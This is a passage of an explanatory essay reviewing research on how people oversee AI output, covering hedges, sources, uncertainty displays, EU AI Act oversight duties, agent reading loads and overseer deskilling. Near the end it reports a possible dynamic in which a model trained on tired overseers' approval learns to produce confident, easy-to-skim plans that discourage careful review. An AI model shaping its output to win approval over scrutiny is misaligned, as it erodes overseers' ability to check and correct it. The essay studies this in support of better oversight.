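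The improvement is surprising because the researchers placed the hedges at random. A hedged answer was as likely to be right as an unhedged one, so people could not have gained by simply distrusting the hedged answers. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. They also caught 43.6% of the unhedged wrong answers, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges, so seeing some hedges may have made them more careful in general.

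Hedging helps people catch wrong answers, but it also leads them to reject right ones. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised the share of wrong answers that people caught from 33% to 48% and the share of right answers they rejected from 5% to 17%. By the break-even formula, an impersonal hedge with these effects improves accuracy only when the hedged answers are right less than about 57% of the time. For a first-person hedge, the threshold is about 70%. Both thresholds are rough because the estimates behind them have wide margins of error. Still, they suggest that a system that is right 95% of the time shouldn't hedge every answer, and that it needs a reasonably good confidence score to choose which ones to hedge.

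Hedges also made people less willing to use the system. Those who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw none. Most participants who saw hedges understood them as intended, as a sign that the system couldn't answer the question well. A few thought the system was avoiding liability or trying to seem human, and someone who believes that has less reason to check the answer.

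The group without AI was the most accurate and the fastest, taking 1.6 minutes per question compared with 2.1 for people who saw unhedged AI answers. About 93% of answers in the group without AI drew on a web search, compared with 19% in the unhedged group. This shows what participants could have achieved by looking things up. The AI search engine was wrong half the time by design, so these results don't mean people should avoid such tools.

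### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An explanation ought to help people find mistakes by giving them something to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 American adults, who answered eight difficult two-choice questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Participants saw answers from a fictional model called Theta, with or without an explanation and with or without three clickable sources. Half of Theta's answers were wrong.

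| What came with the answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 3.0 |

The negative differences mean that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. This is partly because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible.

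Explanations mainly increased trust. People accepted more right answers when these came with an explanation, but also more wrong ones. They were also more confident in their final answers and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. For a wrong answer without sources, adding an explanation cut the share of people who would have asked one from 65% to 28%.

Sources did better on the harder test, leading people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The benefit was smaller when an explanation was also present. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation or making them more prominent, since people may ignore the links after reading a satisfying explanation.

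Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and only 45 clicked on at least one in each of the four tasks that offered them. When people clicked, they caught 37% of wrong answers, compared with 24% when they didn't, and they also rejected fewer right answers. Some of that difference may be due to the sort of person who clicks. Even when people clicked, they accepted most of the wrong answers, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. After opening a page, the reader still has to find the relevant passage and believe it over the AI.

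Links can also make an answer more convincing to people who don't read them. Several participants said sources made Theta's answers more credible, and people were more confident in their final answers when Theta's wrong answers came with links. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users question chatbots, cites earlier research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support. The benefit Kim and colleagues found may therefore not extend to systems whose sources are irrelevant or invented.

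Contradictions in an explanation were another clue that the answer was wrong. When asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share just under half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained such a contradiction. People caught 30% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 17% of those with a consistent one.

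This comparison is weaker than the others because the contradictions arose by accident in three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment also can't show how often people would reject a right answer because of a slip in its explanation. Still, 70% of people accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. An interface that pointed out contradictions might help them, and software could try to detect that two statements in a text contradict each other without knowing which one is false.

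Spotting the contradiction in the Brazil example takes only simple arithmetic. Kim and colleagues point out that a contradiction may have little effect if the text is long or if recognising it takes specialist knowledge. A physicist might see at once that two statements about a material contradict each other, while another reader would see two unrelated facts.

### Warnings, highlighting and withheld answers

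Some designs require more of the reader. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three of them on 400 people, using logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimates of how many beans were in a jar. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made sure that some of the advice was good and some was bad.

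One group saw ordinary advice, and another saw the same advice with a fixed reminder to verify it. A third saw it with uncertain words in pink or red. The fourth saw an "implicit answer", which gave either reasons for an option without naming it or the steps of a calculation without the result.

These results for the logic questions count only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. "Caught" means the participant did not switch to wrong advice.

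| Type of advice | Wrong advice caught | Right advice rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44% | 34% | 10 |
| With a warning | 56% | 29% | 27 |
| With highlighting | 62% | 48% | 14 |
| Implicit answer | 63% | 42% | 21 |

Highlighting and implicit answers reduced overreliance the most, but people who saw them also seem to have rejected more good advice. Only the warning, the simplest design, significantly improved the study's measure of appropriate reliance, which compares how often people follow good and bad advice.

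That result needs confirming. The researchers used only two logic questions and made many comparisons without adjusting for their number, and the evidence for the warning's effect was fairly weak (p = 0.04). Participants' final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, and the warning didn't significantly improve appropriate reliance in the beans task. The warning was the same for good and bad advice, so it could only have helped people tell the two apart by prompting them to think. Bo and colleagues also expect a fixed warning to lose its effect as people get used to it. Evidence from Anthropic's testers, who caught fewer dangerous commands after seeing many permission prompts, suggests that this concern is realistic.

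The possible drawbacks of withholding an answer are clearer in the beans task. If any movement toward the advice counts as relying on it, implicit answers reduced overreliance from 85% to 57% but raised wrongful rejection from 9% to 33%. People had to finish the calculation themselves to use the advice, and some may have decided that this wasn't worth the trouble, even when the result would have improved their estimate. Those who saw implicit answers also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first estimate.

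A different problem with highlighting is that it can reflect uncertainty about wording rather than facts. The colours marked words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability as it wrote. In a sentence about infections, for example, the probability might be split between "rose" and "increased", though both would be equally right or wrong. People who saw highlighted advice rated it less accurate and less helpful than people who saw ordinary advice did. Bo and colleagues note that earlier research on AI-written code got better results by highlighting the parts that a user would probably have to edit.

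Designers have many other ways to mark a doubtful passage. Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues propose and evaluate eight visual conventions for AI-written summaries, mainly for intelligence analysts, in *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration*. They also describe a system in which three virtual agents help the analyst check a text. A convention that readers find clear could still fail to improve their decisions, so it would need the same kind of test as the designs above.

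Bo and colleagues' experiment can't show whether it helps to withhold the AI's answer until the user has tried, because everyone answered first. Schlicker and colleagues tested this with heart sounds and found no overall improvement in accuracy. Delaying the answer may still help. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), making AI advice available almost eliminated people's willingness to leave a question unanswered and nearly doubled their confidence. The effect persisted when the researchers paid people for accuracy. Someone who tries the question before seeing any advice has a chance to notice that they don't know the answer, and might then ask a colleague.

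Confidence was a poor guide in Bo and colleagues' experiment too. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more when they had made the wrong decision about the advice than when they had made the right one. A supervisor who checked only the cases staff felt unsure about could therefore miss many mistakes.

### One score for the answer or several for its parts

A long answer can contain a mixture of solid facts and guesses, so it seems sensible to show which parts are doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people, who answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI that was right on four of them. The AI's text was the same for everyone, but it came with one of four displays:

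- No information about uncertainty.
- A bar showing a single percentage for the whole answer.
- A diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each.
- Red shading on individual words, with darker red for greater uncertainty. Users could set how uncertain a word had to be before the shading appeared.

Participants could also open links or search the web.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Difference |
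|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 17.3% | 31.0 |
| One percentage | 44.9% | 23.4% | 21.5 |
| Percentages for each argument | 48.1% | 18.0% | 30.1 |
| Shaded words | 42.7% | 11.4% | 31.3 |

None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. The smaller difference for the single percentage may be due to chance, since the effect of the AI being right or wrong didn't vary significantly between displays.

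People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI in 73% of cases, compared with 67% for people who saw no display. They rejected fewer right answers but also seem to have caught fewer wrong ones, so the gap between how often they accepted right and wrong answers barely changed. The shading seems only to have raised trust in the AI, which designers of warnings usually want to lower, possibly because unshaded words looked safe. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called it "visual noise".

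People who saw the diagram agreed with the AI about as often as people who saw no display, but they searched the web for 25% of questions, compared with 34%, and were less likely to open links. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these participants treated the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence, which would mean they were checking the AI's answer against the AI's own estimate of its reliability.

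The single percentage and the diagram also made people less confident in their own answers. Lower confidence would be useful if it occurred mainly when people were wrong, but neither display made their answers more accurate.

The quality of the scores probably explains part of the disappointing result. The researchers used the kind of scores existing systems can produce and deliberately did not select them for accuracy. Several participants noticed that the AI's certainty didn't always match the quality of its answers. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, by contrast, people improved when the wording followed a confidence measure that the researchers considered reasonably informative. The two studies differ in many other ways, but together they suggest that designers should make sure a score is informative before deciding how finely to divide it.

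The format of the number may also matter. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes earlier research in which people adjusted their reliance more appropriately when they saw uncertainty as a frequency, such as "wrong in 3 cases out of 10". The results also depended on people's age and familiarity with statistics. Gajcin, Jeromela and colleagues (2026) report in *CURE2026*, a summary of a workshop on the subject, that researchers still haven't agreed on guidelines for communicating uncertainty.

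### Missing knowledge and chance

A percentage also leaves out why the system is unsure. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an estate agent who knows rural homes and has to value a luxury house in a city. The agent might give a wide price range because of inexperience with such houses, or because the prices of similar houses vary. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic, because knowledge is missing, and the second aleatoric, because the outcome depends partly on chance.

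More examples of city houses would reduce the uncertainty that comes from having too few of them, but not the variation in prices. Information missing from the data, such as an unusual feature of the house, might explain some of that variation.

Holstein and colleagues designed two experiments to test how information about the sources of an AI's uncertainty affects people's reliance on its advice, and whether the effect depends on what people already believed. In both experiments, people estimate house prices with advice from an AI. In one, the display attributes the AI's uncertainty either to missing knowledge or to chance. In the other, it divides the uncertainty into these two components and shows both.

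The distinction helps users decide whether to ask a specialist. A specialist may be able to supply knowledge the AI lacks, but may be no better at predicting an outcome that depends on chance. In that case, the user might do better to plan for several outcomes.

Clinicians seem to want different displays depending on whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from missing knowledge. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a survey about AI systems that prescribe drugs, described a scenario of each kind without naming the type of uncertainty. When the uncertainty came from chance, 71% of clinicians wanted a summary of the competing options and 15% wanted the AI to give no recommendation. When it came from missing knowledge, 37% wanted the summary and 47% wanted no recommendation. The survey measured preferences, so it doesn't show which display would lead to better prescriptions.

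A system that gives no recommendation can't mislead anyone, but it also withholds some right answers. Kim and colleagues' 2024 results allow a rough comparison between withholding answers and hedging them. On questions the AI got wrong, people without AI were right 65% of the time, compared with 52% for people who saw a wrong answer with a first-person hedge. On questions it got right, the figures were 78% without AI and 89% with a hedged answer. Based on these figures, withholding an answer is better than hedging it only if the answer has less than about a 53% chance of being right, which is barely above chance on a yes-or-no question. Clinicians who know more than the participants did, or who tend to defer to the AI, might be better off without a recommendation even when the AI is more accurate than that.

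### What a display can't supply

No display based on the model's confidence can flag an error when the model is confident in its wrong answer. In the hospital example, the manager would probably have seen a reassuring number. A good confidence score makes this worse in one way, because people who have learned to rely on it have less reason to check an answer with a high score. One participant in Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

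People would miss many errors even if the system flagged every one. In that experiment, participants accepted 48% of the wrong answers that carried a first-person hedge. They might have taken the hedges more seriously if they had learned from experience that a hedge usually meant a mistake, but they answered only eight questions and got no feedback.

A flag also doesn't show the user what to do next. Villavicencio and colleagues found that many participants who tried to verify the AI's answers still missed the errors. One described checking carefully through web searches and being very confident in the results, but got only half of the questions right. They conclude that prompting people to think critically isn't enough on difficult subjects, and that people also need help understanding what they are checking.

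If the hospital's system had shown 60% confidence, the manager might have rechecked the totals, which were all correct, while a clinical coder would have had a better idea of where to look. A note describing the assumption about the codes would have helped the manager more than a percentage. But the system can write that note only if it has identified the assumption, and listing every assumption would make the important one hard to find.

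These experiments don't show how much more a specialist than a novice gains from a warning, because most of the researchers tried to keep subject knowledge out. In 2024, Kim and colleagues chose medical questions that lay people were unlikely to be able to answer, and Villavicencio and colleagues excluded people who worked in medicine. Bo and colleagues avoided questions that depended on specialist facts. Steyvers and colleagues expected most of their participants to lack expertise in the subjects of the multiple-choice questions. These choices were reasonable, since a participant who already knows the answer reveals little about the display, but they mean the results mostly describe how novices respond to a warning.

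A specialist might respond quite differently. They could settle in seconds a doubtful point that would take a novice an hour, so each flag would be more useful to them and each false alarm would waste less of their time. They might also need fewer flags, or ignore a flag on a point they felt sure about. Familiarity with statistics, which mattered in the research on frequencies, is a separate skill from domain expertise. It helps people understand what "3 cases out of 10" means, but it doesn't help them identify which three are wrong.

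All of these experiments also tested single answers or short pieces of advice. Gajcin and colleagues think that communicating uncertainty is harder when several agents work together, because users face uncertainty from all of them without direct access to what they did. A percentage beside the final report might hide a doubtful early step. Showing one beside every step could produce hundreds of numbers, and someone who knows the work would still have to decide which steps mattered.

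## What companies and the law ask of the overseer, and whether people can do it

AI companies generally leave the last check to the user. Chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes and that people should check important information. Mitchell and colleagues point out that industry guidelines, policy recommendations and the products themselves tell users to "audit" outputs, "review" claims, "prevent" harm and "double-check" for mistakes. They complain that the products contain almost nothing to help people do this.

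A general notice appears beside right and wrong answers alike, and it doesn't explain how to check them.

### When an agent should stop and ask

Anthropic also puts some of the burden on the agent. In an April 2026 post on trustworthy agents, it writes that an agent will often meet things its plan didn't cover. The agent should research the facts it can find for itself, and stop to ask about preferences and intentions, which only the user can settle. In Anthropic's example, an agent is submitting receipts from a business trip when the employer's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit. The agent hasn't seen the employer's rules on expenses, so before resubmitting the claim it could check with the user about looking up the policy.

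An agent that never stops to ask may misread what the user wanted, but stopping at every question would cause it to lose most of its usefulness. Anthropic teaches Claude when to pause by putting it in ambiguous situations during training and rewarding it for pausing instead of assuming. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic also uses in training, favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions.

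This approach works if the agent can look up the missing fact or the user can supply it. In the hospital example neither was possible, so the agent would have had to suggest asking somebody else.

For longer tasks, Anthropic offers Plan Mode, in which Claude Code presents its whole plan for the user to edit and approve before it acts. Anthropic introduced it because users sometimes tune out repeated permission requests. In March 2026, users were accepting 93% of these requests. But a plan shows only what the agent intends to do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

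### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include certain systems used in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and AI built into some regulated products. A program that marks students' exams could fall under these rules. The hospital manager's analysis of infections and a coding agent that writes ordinary business software probably wouldn't.

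Article 14 deals mainly with design. Its current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, to enable overseers to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance.
- Remain aware of automation bias.
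- Interpret the system's output correctly.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

A provider can supply a stop button and describe the limits it knows about, but not everything an overseer needs to recognise a malfunction, such as the clinical coder's knowledge of what happened in the sixth year. Training in the subject isn't always enough, since only six of the 48 doctors and medical students in the heart-sound experiment mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable.

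Knowing about automation bias may do little to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The paper also examines how hard it would be to enforce a duty to make people aware of the bias. A court could establish whether the instructions warned about overreliance much more easily than whether an overseer had the warning in mind at a given time.

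The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor each system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

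The article doesn't specify what the overseer must be competent in. One employer might consider a course on the software sufficient, while another might assign someone who has done the work for years. The course would prepare people for visible failures, but they would still miss many silent ones. The reference to support could matter just as much, because even a competent person can't check much in 30 seconds per case.

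The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is judged disproportionate. One objection is therefore enough to block an identification. If each reviewer catches 80% of errors and rejects 5% of correct outputs, like the hypothetical expert from earlier, and the two judge independently, they will block 96% of the wrong identifications and about 10% of the right ones. That is a sensible trade if a wrong identification does far more harm than a missed one. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake, and they would then block fewer of the wrong identifications than this calculation suggests.

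### When the duties apply

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems in the listed fields, such as employment and education, but the EU postponed them shortly before. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm A&O Shearman (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The wording of the duty to assign competent overseers didn't change, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

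The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official harmonised standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and are still working on the rest.

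Oversight may be especially hard to standardise. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess it. An inspector can press a stop button to see whether it works, but would need something like the experiments with planted errors to find out whether the overseer knows when to press it.

A more general duty on AI literacy has applied since February 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. A&O Shearman describes the amended version as an "obligation of means", which means organisations must make an effort but don't have to guarantee a result. But the hospital manager wouldn't have learned from a course on how language models work that the diagnosis codes had changed.

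### How much people check

Many people say they already check what AI tells them. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey by researchers at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute of a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States. Of the respondents, 63% used generative AI at least rarely, about 70% said it makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% considered its results very trustworthy. Among those who answered a question about checking, about 75% said they checked its output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other online sources.

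People who check "at least some of the time" could still leave most answers unchecked, and people may not act as they report. In Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, most participants never clicked on a source. The survey also dates from May 2025, when far fewer people used agents. People can reasonably check a date or a dosage by searching the web, but no web page would have revealed the fault in the hospital's analysis.

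Companies have a reason to rethink their notices, because survey respondents disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes and responded more favourably to guidance about checking results and giving feedback. That fits the interface experiments, where many people who tried to verify an answer didn't know how. Kelley and colleagues cite another obstacle from a survey of knowledge workers, some of whom said they lacked the time to think critically about AI output.

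### How much there is to read

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own workforce, found that human attention had become the bottleneck on work there. By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person.

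Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees, reading 250 words per minute, would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) compares these estimates with a 40-hour week.

| Department | Hours needed to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
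| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At that reading speed, 424 hours of reading comes to more than six million words. A week has only 168 hours, so no engineer could read them all in that time.

These figures don't measure how much reading good oversight would take. Much of what an agent writes is intermediate work that nobody needs to see if the result is easy to test. But 250 words per minute is an ordinary reading speed, and checking a contract or a calculation takes longer. The 80% is also hard to interpret, because an agent may be waiting while its user is at lunch. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

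Employees have responded by building tools to monitor their agents, and some have set up agents to review other agents' work or sort their requests. The share of interactive sessions devoted to this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. Sorting helps because the agents are bad at indicating how urgent a request is. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger. According to Hochstein, the agents can't judge when to interrupt because they lack a good model of what the engineer is doing.

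Anthropic is an extreme case because it makes the agents and encourages staff to use them for nearly everything, but the legal problem is similar wherever agents work quickly. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that people may be unable to oversee agents that act at superhuman speed, especially when several agents interact. It also warns that an emergency stop or rollback may come too late for an irreversible action. The paper adds that even where effective oversight is possible, it can cost so much that it undermines the reason for using an agent.

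### Whether overseeing AI wears away skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's argument about lost skills to agents, saying that people who no longer do the work themselves get less practice at looking for evidence and comparing explanations, and so become worse at judging what the agent did.

They also describe a complication that process plants didn't have. Companies train AI models partly on people's approval, and a tired overseer may approve a plan because it sounds confident and is easy to skim. If training treats that approval as success, the model will learn to produce more plans like it, even if nobody intends this, which makes careful review even less likely. This is plausible, but the paper presents it as a possibility and doesn't show it happening in a deployed agent.

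The evidence for the loss of skill is also incomplete. It comes largely from earlier automation, self-reports and studies of other tasks. One study, which Mitchell and colleagues call initial evidence, found reduced connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model. Reduced connectivity doesn't establish that these people would be worse at finding errors in someone else's essay.

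Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that points out possible polyps during a colonoscopy, and afterwards used it for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

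The doctors were experienced and the outcome matters to patients, but the study was observational, so something else may have changed when the AI arrived. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled between the two periods, from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over many years. The doctors might instead have become less attentive because they were used to having help, in which case a reminder or a few weeks without AI might restore the earlier rate.

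The study therefore supports the concern but doesn't settle it. It measured how well doctors found adenomas unaided, and didn't test whether they noticed when the AI had missed one. The two abilities are probably related, since a doctor who can't see an adenoma can't notice that the AI has missed it. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to work with AI for a year and others to work without it, keep their workloads similar, and test both groups on the same recordings with some of the AI's markings removed.

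Programmers have similar worries. In an earlier study of its own staff, Anthropic reported that some feared losing the deeper skills they needed to write and critique code. One said that when output comes so easily, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something". Others were working confidently in areas they would once have avoided, so AI may give people a wider range of skills but weaken some of the ones they have.

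Another concern is whether there will be enough experts in the future. Junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires between early 2025 and 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Hochstein argues that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers were putting more weight on autonomy and judgment relative to technical domain expertise. Overseers may still need as much knowledge of the subject, though, because judgment in a field may come largely from having worked in it.

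### What might help overseers

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes both to the agents and to the workplaces that use them. Designers could require people to record their own view before seeing the agent's, or ask them at a high-stakes moment what assumption their approval rests on. That question might have helped the hospital manager, if only by giving them something to raise with a clinical coder. However, recording a view first didn't improve accuracy in the heart-sound experiment.

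Other proposals save the overseer's attention for decisions that need it. An agent could finish a logical unit of work before presenting it all together, while software checked anything that didn't require judgment. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also choose overseers who know the subject, stop rewarding them for how much they approve, and make sure they don't personally benefit from approving the work.

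Employers also need to know whether any of this works. Planting known errors in the agent's work, much as Anthropic did with its testers, shows directly whether the overseer catches them. Employers could also track how long people spend on each review and how often they disagree with the agent, but a fall in disagreements is as ambiguous as a fall in interruptions.

Someone who knows the subject would have to write the planted errors, or the test would cover only faults that anyone could see. The employer would also have to remove the ones the overseer missed, before they did harm. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well. An overseer who knows that a tenth of the items contain planted errors might start rejecting a tenth of the items, so the employer would need to count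 false alarms too.

Anthropic now proposes to publish measurements of oversight inside AI companies. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists how well people can oversee and intervene in agents' actions as one of three areas the public should be able to follow. The company plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures.

### The case for checking less

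Agents need less correction than they used to. In the same study of its staff, Anthropic found that Claude Code took about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10, and interventions per session were still falling in later figures. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the workforce study, reports that Anthropic's engineers deleted or reverted code written by agents no more often than code written by people. If the agents' work is as good as people's, reading every line of it would be a poor use of an engineer's time.

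That result is encouraging, but engineers revert code only when they find something wrong with it, and judging by Baumann and colleagues' logs, security weaknesses often escape notice. The workforce study also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and the timing of adoption wasn't random.

Constant suspicion also causes problems. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people shouldn't have to watch an AI system in detail or correct it routinely, and that the organisation should reconfigure or replace a system that requires this. Interventions should be occasional, and the system should make them easy to start, finish and undo, so that a person can correct one decision and let the work continue. The break-even formula gives another reason to intervene sparingly when the model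 is very accurate.

Herrmann also describes interventions that teach people where a system is reliable. Suppose an AI warns that a factory pump is about to fail. The operator gets a spare ready but leaves the old pump running to see whether the prediction comes true. Later, the operator might look up earlier warnings that proved correct and check whether a less sensitive setting would still have produced them. This takes some knowledge of pumps and adds to it. But leaving the old pump running is safe only because the operator can replace it quickly if the warning was right.

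Mitchell and colleagues reject the hope that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. An agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise, rather than returning pages to evaluate, and its abilities change faster than people can learn its weaknesses. They also reject the idea that better training will make oversight unnecessary, partly because people's approval doesn't reliably show that anyone reviewed the work properly.

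Even so, they treat expert attention as scarce and propose saving it for the decisions that need it. An engineer at Anthropic who read for ten hours a week would get through about 2% of what their agents wrote. If they chose passages at random, they would see about 2% of the errors. To find many more, they would need tests that catch routine faults, an agent that flags its own doubtful assumptions, or enough experience of the work to know where it usually goes wrong.
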